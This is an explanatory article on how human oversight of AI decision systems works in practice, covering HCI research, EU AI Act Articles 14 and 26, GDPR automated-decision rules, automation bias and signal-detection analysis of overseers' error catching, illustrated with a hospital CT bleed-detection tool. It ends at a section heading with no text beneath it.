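# Human Oversight of AI Systems in Practice: What Human-Computer Interaction Research Shows About Oversight and Accountability

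## What human oversight is and who takes part in it

In human oversight of an AI system, people deliberately monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. The people assigned to do this are called overseers. A hiring manager may check an automated interview score before deciding whom to invite, and an air traffic controller may reject a flight path that software proposes. Lawmakers and companies rely on overseers to make risky uses of AI acceptable. For instance, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Oversight works only if the overseer can notice the system's mistakes and act on them. Much of the research on whether people manage this comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computer systems and how the design of those systems changes what people do.

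### How researchers study it

HCI researchers study oversight with several methods, each of which has limits. In a controlled experiment, they give everyone the same cases, change one thing between groups (say, whether the screen shows an explanation) and count how many planted errors each group catches. They can then attribute a difference between the groups to that change. But most such experiments are short and take place outside the participants' own jobs, as Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For their own field research, they spent three months accompanying eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. They sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. Unlike an hour in a laboratory, a study like this can show how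 a job wears on people over a semester. It can't show how common the effect is, and the researchers say eight people are too few for statistical tests.

Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. Co-design involves future users in designing a tool. For example, users and industry practitioners helped design WeAudit, a platform for public auditing of algorithms, which Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University presented at a 2025 seminar reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Co-design shows what people want to see and do, but not whether the finished tool helps them. Usage logs cover far more decisions than any observer could watch, but an "accepted" entry doesn't show whether the person studied the output for five minutes or never looked at it. The seminar's participants therefore favoured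 mixing methods and comparing alternative designs.

### The definition and its parts

One example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain. A patient arrives with a head injury, and a scanner produces a CT series, a stack of X-ray slices through the head. If an AI tool finds signs of acute bleeding in the slices, it flags the scan, moves it up the radiologists' worklist, gives a probability score, highlights the suspect region and may supply a pre-worded report. A radiologist reads the images, changes the report where necessary and signs it. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

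Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use this case to illustrate a framework that grew out of the same seminar. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often from different parts of an organisation, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is more effective the more it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

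*Deliberate* excludes chance discoveries. If a passing nurse happens to notice that the tool has highlighted a harmless calcification, the patient benefits, but the hospital has no oversight until it designates someone, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. *Distributed* means that several people may share the work. For example, an operator might watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over months. To *monitor* is to compare what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. *Intervening* can range from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and it requires both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out.

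The framework divides *effective* oversight into three grades, each harder to reach than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. For example, if the images never reach the AI server, the radiologist reads them unaided. In error detection, the tool appears to work, and the radiologist has to recognise that a particular output is wrong. In synergy, the radiologist and the tool together outperform either alone.

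Reduced harm is hard to measure. A hospital knows which harms occurred, but it would also need to know which ones would have occurred without oversight. The seminar participants suggested measuring a system's performance with and without oversight, which is probably easier in a laboratory than on a ward. The word "sufficiently" also leaves open how much remaining risk is tolerable. Somebody has to decide that, and the seminar's legal group concluded that legal criteria alone can't settle it.

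### Two layers, three levels

The framework separates the work done with an AI system from the oversight of that work. The *task layer* contains the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. For the CT tool, these are the reading of head scans, the software, the radiologists and emergency clinicians, and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The *oversight layer* has its own task, technology, personnel and organisation. It includes the software that records diagnoses for audit, the senior radiologist who audits them, the clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and the hours the hospital allots to oversight.

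Overseers work in a loop that runs between the layers. They monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what their intervention did. The loop can fail at any step. Monitoring fails if the relevant cue is missing from the screen, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no workable action exists at that moment.

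One pass through the loop can take seconds or months, so Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Their appendix fills these in for the CT tool:

| Level | Who watches | What they see | What they can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | One patient's images, the tool's flag, score and highlighting, the history and earlier scans | Override or ignore the output, look again, reorder the worklist, ask for a second opinion, alert the clinical team | Continuously, while reading |
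| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Restrict or suspend the tool, recalibrate or retrain the model, alter the interface, protocols or training | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Require retraining, restrict the tool's use, withdraw certification, impose sanctions | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents |

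The table shows how little any one person sees. A radiologist who spots a bleed that the tool missed can correct that patient's report, but she can't tell from one case whether the tool has started to miss such bleeds on a new scanner. The safety team could see that pattern across many cases if radiologists report discrepancies and the software logs overrides, but its averages may hide the clinical detail that would explain the pattern. A hospital that buys the tool depends on the vendor to retrain it, so the hospital's own staff may only be able to switch it off for some patients and file a report.

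The framework's levels are not entirely consistent. The main text describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, while the CT appendix describes scheduled audits and responses to incidents, which is surely closer to how regulators work. The framework is also a proposal, and it has been tried out only by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. But the exercise provides no evidence that organisations that complete the template catch more errors.

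### Gates and switches

People who write about oversight usually refer to a "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three sources. In aviation, it meant a user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it meant someone who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, it meant someone whose interactions supplied further training data. The phrase can therefore describe both a person who labels pictures for a model and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

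Baum and Laux (2026), who also co-authored the framework, propose in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* to sort this out by cause and effect. Their test is to consider the same process without the person. If it can no longer produce an effective decision, the person is *in the loop* and works as a gate. If it produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them, the person is *on the loop* and works as a switch. A scale of automation levels from 2000 does not mark this distinction. At its level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Level 6 looks like one more increment of machine authority, but the human's silence now allows the action instead of blocking it.

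By this test, a radiologist using the CT tool has two roles. She is a gate for the report, which can't go out without her signature. She is also a switch for the worklist, because the tool reorders it on its own and she can move a scan back up or down. Whether someone is in or on the loop therefore depends on the process, and "our system has a human in the loop" means little unless the speaker names that process.

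Baum and Laux also distinguish three modes of being on the loop. In the *synchronous* mode, the person can step in before an output takes effect, as the radiologist can with the worklist. This includes decisions that wait overnight for a batch review. In the *asynchronous* mode, the person reviews what has already happened and changes what the system will do next. A monthly audit of missed bleeds may protect future patients, but it can't help those already affected. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed worked this way, reading chat logs after the students had received their answers. In the *anticipatory* mode, the person sets limits before the system runs, for example when a hospital committee confines the CT tool to certain patient groups. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if the committee can inspect the results and revise the limit; otherwise it is only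 a design choice. Sometimes anticipatory control is the only kind possible. For example, a driver can't veto an automatic emergency brake in time, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

The taxonomy is useful in practice for assessing routine sign-offs. Suppose the radiologist is thirty scans behind and signs the tool's pre-worded reports without opening the images. She is still a gate, since no report leaves without her signature, but she would sign a wrong report as readily as a right one, so her signature doesn't reduce risk. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if the organisation has systematically prepared them and they are in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The hurried radiologist doesn't meet this definition. A colleague who studies how the tool orders the worklist, finds the order sound and leaves it alone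 does meet it, because she would have intervened if the order had been bad.

A radiologist who reads every scan carefully before she signs prevents harm, so it seems wrong to say that she does not oversee the tool merely because her signature is compulsory. Baum and Laux reply that she is both a signatory, who is part of the process, and an overseer, who watches it from outside. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, and the framework of Gaube and colleagues does without it, treating her corrections simply as real-time oversight. Under either definition, a signature shows only that the process includes a sign-off step. To show that there is oversight, a hospital would have to show that its radiologists disagree with the tool when it is wrong.

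The double role also has a drawback, because a person who helps run a process may be too involved to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, or building the system to show when the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither step removes the tension.

Apart from the gate and the switch, they also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist who weighs the image and the patient's history alongside the tool's flag could. A clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may have learned to recognise danger the way the system does, and may do so even when she overrules it. Her judgment then comes partly from the system, which makes it a weaker check on the system. Having people monitor a task instead of doing it themselves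 doesn't necessarily make their job easier, a point Lisanne Bainbridge made in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

### The people around the system

The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux take both terms from the AI Act. In the CT case, the provider is the software vendor and the deployer is the hospital. These roles are less clear at night, when some hospitals send their scans to an outside reading service that may run a different AI system.

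An *operator* does a task with the system, here the radiologist who writes the report. An *overseer* monitors the system and intervenes. One person can hold both roles, as the reporting radiologist does. The senior radiologist who audits her work and the clinical safety officer are also overseers, though they may never touch the tool during a shift. The *affected person* is the patient, who has the most to lose but can't see or change the flag or the score. The *regulator* can take the tool off the market, though it never sees the patient's scan.

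*User* is the most ambiguous of these terms. It sometimes means the operator, but it also covers people who use AI for their own purposes, such as someone who confides in a mental-health chatbot. In her talk at the 2025 seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the AI Act doesn't oblige private end-users to conduct oversight, though in practice some do. In the insulin example from Gaube and colleagues, a person with type 1 diabetes wears a pump that adjusts the dose automatically, often during sleep. The wearer operates the pump, watches its alarms and overrides its suggestions, and is also the person a wrong dose would harm. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out plans on a user's behalf, create a similar overlap of roles when they prompt the user to approve their actions.

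### Reliance and accountability

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. With the CT tool, it may be most dangerous when the tool flags nothing, because this reassures the radiologist and she looks at the scan less carefully than she otherwise would have. A radiologist who examines the image thoroughly and still misses the bleed has made a different kind of mistake.

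*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The radiologist can fail at this by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one, though discussions of oversight tend to focus on the first. If she overrode the tool every time, she would let none of its errors through, but she would also discard everything it got right. A count of overrides alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

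*Accountability* concerns what happens afterwards. Most researchers on algorithms borrow their definition from Mark Bovens's 2007 study of European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Either can be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court or an audit office.

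Two choices in this definition matter for AI. First, Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman may secure redress without being able to punish anyone. Second, he holds that transparency is not enough. A hospital that posts its CT tool's error rates on a website is being transparent, but it is not accountable unless a specific body can question it about those rates and act on the answers.

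The CT tool creates several such relations. The radiologist answers to her department, the hospital to its regulator, and the vendor to the regulator and, under contract, to the hospital. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) adds that the party that delegates a task and the party that demands the justification may be different organisations. All of them need records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that, on Bovens's model, any form of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. But an audit log that shows the radiologist accepted the output at 3:14 in the morning is less likely to show how many scans were waiting or why the vendor chose that alert threshold. A forum that has only the log will find her conduct easier to judge than the hospital's or the vendor's. She may then become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls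 a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Patients can also try to start the process themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes challenges from below as accountability-seeking, in which people claim the role of a forum and demand explanations, remedies or changes from those who design, deploy or govern a system. The people they challenge may comply, offer a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse. But the patient in the CT case can't ask why software moved his scan down the queue if nobody has told him that it did.

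## What the law asks of overseers and what they need to do it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people. Neither article gives the overseers any duties. If a hospital's radiologist never looked past the CT tool's flags, a regulator applying these articles would ask whether the tool's provider and the hospital had enabled her to do better.

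### The duties in the AI Act

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five abilities the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

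Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The CT tool's vendor might have to disclose that the software does worse on small bleeds, and someone at the hospital would need figures that show when its accuracy drops. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a person makes decisions based on the system's recommendations.

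Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the available interpretation tools and methods. A radiologist who sees a score of 80 should know whether it means that 80 in 100 such scans contain a bleed, or only that the software ranks this scan above most others. Overseers must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Someone could switch off the CT tool and let the scans appear in order of arrival, but stopping a factory robot that is holding a heavy part requires a more careful procedure.

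The article adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

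Under the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the CT tool, competence might mean the ability to read head scans unaided, training might cover the tool's known errors, and authority would include the right to overrule it without asking permission. Support could mean technical help or enough time. The article defines none of these terms and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use and notify the authorities if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

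Providers and deployers don't have to comply with either article yet, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary from 29 July, confirms that the amendments are in force. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The date for AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* links the postponement to delays in the harmonised standards, the technical specifications meant to help organisations comply.

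The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which covers everyone who works with an AI system on an organisation's behalf. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that these people had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. Article 26 is stricter about the overseers of high-risk systems, who must have the "necessary" competence, but this requirement is hard to enforce until someone specifies what that competence is.

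### When a decision counts as human

Many laws take a different approach and restrict the decisions that a machine may make alone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that describe a human role in the use of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". These numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the documents through recent legislation, academic literature and news stories, and ten of them concern American risk-assessment tools chosen because they were controversial.

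The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation escape the restriction by having an employee click "approve". European regulators addressed this in 2018 guidance that required oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

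The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which concerned credit scores. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the court's test for an automated decision is whether the final decision, here to grant or refuse a loan, was decisively based on the automated one before it. This applies even if a loan officer had both the formal and the practical power to decide otherwise.

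Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to ignore the score. If the score still determined their decisions, Article 22 would apply. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. After SCHUFA, that view seems too optimistic, because Article 14 concerns what a person is able to do, while the court asked what determined the result. The court's test is hard to apply, though. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

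The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Unlike SCHUFA, which depends on the weight of the score, the UK test therefore depends on what the reviewer contributed. The Act also permits most solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, including human intervention on request.

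### Green's two charges

Green argues that all these rules are based on the mistaken assumption that people can do what is required of them. He cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice and overrode good advice, and studies of real use with similar results. For example, police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Explanations of the algorithm's output have not reliably helped, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

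Another reason to expect oversight to fail is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green, like Bainbridge, thinks this checking can be harder than the original work. Some of the guidance he reviewed makes matters worse by warning that a decision counts as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, even though a conscientious reviewer of an accurate system should agree with it most of the time. If a system needs frequent correction, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

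Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and about due process, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway.

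Agencies can use the same reasoning to promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's public employment service said its algorithm for sorting job seekers was objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". When such a system goes wrong, its managers can blame the employee who was supposed to review it.

The evidence for the first charge supports a weaker claim than "people cannot do this". Green notes that staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and he leaves open how good oversight could become. He also assessed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which called for competent and trained overseers only in a non-binding recital. Article 26 has since made this a binding rule.

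The second charge holds even if oversight sometimes works. If reviewers caught half of a system's errors, the people who chose the system would still have to justify the other half. Green therefore wants agencies to prove that an algorithm is appropriate, and that any planned oversight works, before they are allowed to use it.

### Twelve assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar conclusion three years later. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists what it considers twelve flawed assumptions about the oversight of automated decisions and illustrates each with a case or a study. The table uses the paper's term for a system's overseer, "operator".

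| Concerns | Assumption | Case or study |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| Technology | It will hand unusual cases over to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Interaction | Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
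| Interaction | A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to the English exams regulator couldn't change its grading algorithm |
| Interaction | People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down |
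| Interaction | Operators have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had heavy workloads, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Interaction | Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's treatment advice |
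| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret scores for partner violence |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver watched a television show |
| Behaviour | Operators want to do it properly | Staff of Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, had targets that rewarded the number of notices they issued |

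These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, since the EDPS picked most of them because something went wrong. Some are also ambiguous. The Durham officers may have often followed the tool because they deferred to it, or because they considered each suspect carefully and agreed. The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated wherever its operators rely heavily on its advice, which is a sensible precaution when nobody can tell deference from agreement.

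### What an overseer needs

Green and the EDPS explain why oversight fails. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions for oversight to work. An overseer must have the power to make a relevant difference (*causal power*), know enough about the situation (*epistemic access*), be able to choose an action and carry it out (*self-control*), and want to do the job properly (*fitting intentions*). Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

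Article 14 covers causal power best, meaning the overseer's ability to change what happens. It requires that overseers be able to override the system or stop it, and Article 26 requires that they have authority. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" from causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. An override available for only a fraction of a second is hardly better.

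England's 2020 exam grades show what happens without such power. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but, in the EDPS's account, faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm.

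The EDPS uses this case to illustrate operators who can't override a system, but the experts in it lacked authority over the design and were not checking individual grades. An override "in any particular situation", as Article 14 provides, would have let an examiner raise one student's grade without changing the formula that held students to their school's record. Whether an overseer has enough causal power therefore depends on where the risk comes from, and power over single outputs is not enough when the flaw is in the whole system.

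For epistemic access, Article 14 requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and Article 26 requires competence and training. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't mention the system's input. If the hospital's archive sent the CT tool another patient's scan, the result could look plausible, and only someone who checked the input would know it was worthless. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the relevance of any input data they control, but it doesn't require that overseers be able to see those data.

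Self-control is less secure. An overseer can lose it through lack of sleep, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues think the rights to override and stop the system reflect both self-control and causal power. This seems generous, since a stop button doesn't keep anyone alert. The Uber driver had the means to intervene but wasn't watching the road. The law comes closest to addressing the problem by requiring deployers to give overseers "support", which could include breaks and a manageable workload, though the article mentions neither.

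Article 14 contains almost nothing about fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the Act regulates conduct, not motives, and suggest that its heavy penalties will encourage people to comply. But those penalties apply to organisations, whose interests may be part of the problem. Robodebt's staff could have rejected a doubtful debt notice, but their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't.

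Legislators could regulate the conditions that shape overseers' motives, though they can't order overseers to care. For instance, Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also watch an AI system for unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable, her two roles conflict. A duty to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, some will let a doubtful output pass.

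### Is an effective overseer a responsible one?

Sterz and colleagues also connect their conditions to moral responsibility. Under the definition they use, a person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, a deployer can't make people responsible for a system just by naming them its overseers. Ofqual's advisers weren't responsible for the grading because they couldn't change it. Several people can share responsibility, so the hospital remains responsible for its share even when the radiologist is responsible too.

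But the definition excuses some people who seem blameworthy. Sterz and colleagues count intoxication as a loss of self-control, so by their definition a radiologist who gets drunk before a night shift and misses a bleed is not responsible for the miss. One reply, which philosophers call tracing, is that she was in control when she decided to drink, and her responsibility carries over from that decision. This is plausible, and it also covers a radiologist who doesn't know about a bleed because she chose not to open the images. But it means that a person can be responsible for a failure without meeting the three conditions when it happens. For overseers, the earlier decision often belonged to someone else, such as a manager who gave the radiologist more scans than anyone could read.

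Equating responsibility with effectiveness also assumes that both require the same amount of power, knowledge and control. A careful radiologist might catch six in ten of the bleeds that the tool misses when the hospital needs her to catch nine. She is responsible for how she reads each scan, and she wants to get it right, but the risk remains too high. Sterz and colleagues leave the word "sufficient" vague on purpose so that their conditions fit many settings, but the equivalence holds only if "sufficient" means the same amount for responsibility as for effectiveness.

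The EDPS, by contrast, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An overseer could meet all four conditions and still miss too much, and the deployer would find out only by measuring outcomes. The conditions are more useful as a list of what to provide before overseers start work. Sterz and colleagues also caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary between countries and areas of law, so the conditions can't be used to determine who is liable in court.

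### Automation bias as a legal term

Automation bias is the only error of judgment that Article 14 names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the article is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find the choice odd because overseers are subject to other biases, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. During drafting, the European Parliament referred to experiments on excessive trust in AI, but the final Act gives little explanation for the choice.

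The wording leaves unclear who has to prevent the bias. Article 14 addresses the provider, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where the overseers work. Its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, poor training and the design of the interface. The provider controls only the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it plausible to read Article 26 in light of Article 14. If competence and training are "necessary" for oversight, and the legislator considers automation bias important enough to name, then deployers should have to address the causes they control. No court could have confirmed this interpretation, since neither article applies yet.

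It is also unclear what the responsible party must achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight and a warning that changes nothing isn't effective. A provider could also go too far and design the system so that overseers reject more of its output. This would reduce automation bias, but overseers would also reject more correct results, which would harm the deployer and the people those results concern. Laux and Ruschemeier take the Act's silence about algorithm aversion as a sign that the legislator is less concerned about this kind of error.

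A breach would be difficult to prove. Awareness is a state of mind. Courts regularly establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but overseers may be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an overseer's bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty. But one bad decision rarely demonstrates bias, since a radiologist who read the scan carefully can miss the same bleed that the tool missed. To rule that out, an investigator would need many decisions, and ideally a comparison with how radiologists read the same scans without the tool. Recreating the work as an experiment after the fact would probably cost too much for most lawsuits.

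For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable method. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and check the system's records for signs of inattention, such as approvals made seconds apart. This makes record-keeping important, and it makes claims about a deployer's working conditions easier to support than claims about a single decision.

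Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been, and sometimes there is no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers a shortlist fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is then 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test. With numbers this small, an overseer might still judge the selection fair and let it stand. EU anti-discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold, because the law relies more on context than on statistics. Anyone who later wanted to show that automation bias had influenced her would first have to establish that her decision was wrong.

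Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with what is known about its causes and remedies. The most rigorous standard would require testing each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they expect little willingness to bear the cost.

Better standards would also not help with systems that fall outside the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide, without prior review by an authority, that a system used in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk. One possible ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Even if the provider sincerely intends this, the person may still defer to the system, and Article 14 would not apply despite this automation bias.

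## How well people detect AI errors

Overseers can reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so the number of mistakes they catch doesn't show whether oversight improves a system's results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this problem with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that describes how well people distinguish a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output among correct ones.

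### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she flags. Signal detection theory explains both rates by her *sensitivity*, which is her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her *threshold*, which is how suspicious she has to be before she flags an output.

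Suppose a radiologist checks a CT tool's verdict on every head scan. Wrong verdicts usually make her more suspicious than correct ones, but not always. She may see nothing wrong when the tool misses a tiny bleed, and she may doubt a correct verdict on a blurred scan. If she lowers her threshold for overruling the tool, she catches more of its errors but also overrules more correct verdicts. If she raises it, she does less of both. To catch more errors without overruling more correct verdicts, she has to get better at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones, perhaps by learning what the tool's typical mistakes look like. Telling her to "be more critical of the AI" probably only lowers her threshold.

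A hypothetical example shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. An AI system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and 5% of them are wrong. An overseer reviews every answer and reverses the ones she thinks are wrong. If her hit rate is 60%, she corrects 30 of the 50 errors. If her false-alarm rate is 10%, she also reverses 95 of the 950 correct answers. Her review therefore raises the number of wrong answers from 50 to 115, even though she caught most of the system's errors.

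With a false-alarm rate of 2%, she would spoil only 19 answers, and the total would fall to 39. But she can't get that result just by flagging fewer answers. If her suspicion of correct and incorrect answers follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width (the usual assumption in the theory), raising her threshold until the false-alarm rate drops to 2% would also cut her hit rate to about 30%, so she would fix 15 errors and create 19. Even at the best possible threshold, an overseer with this sensitivity would fix about six errors and create about three.

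| AI's error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No overseer | No overseer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | No overseer | No overseer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 24 |

### When oversight reduces errors

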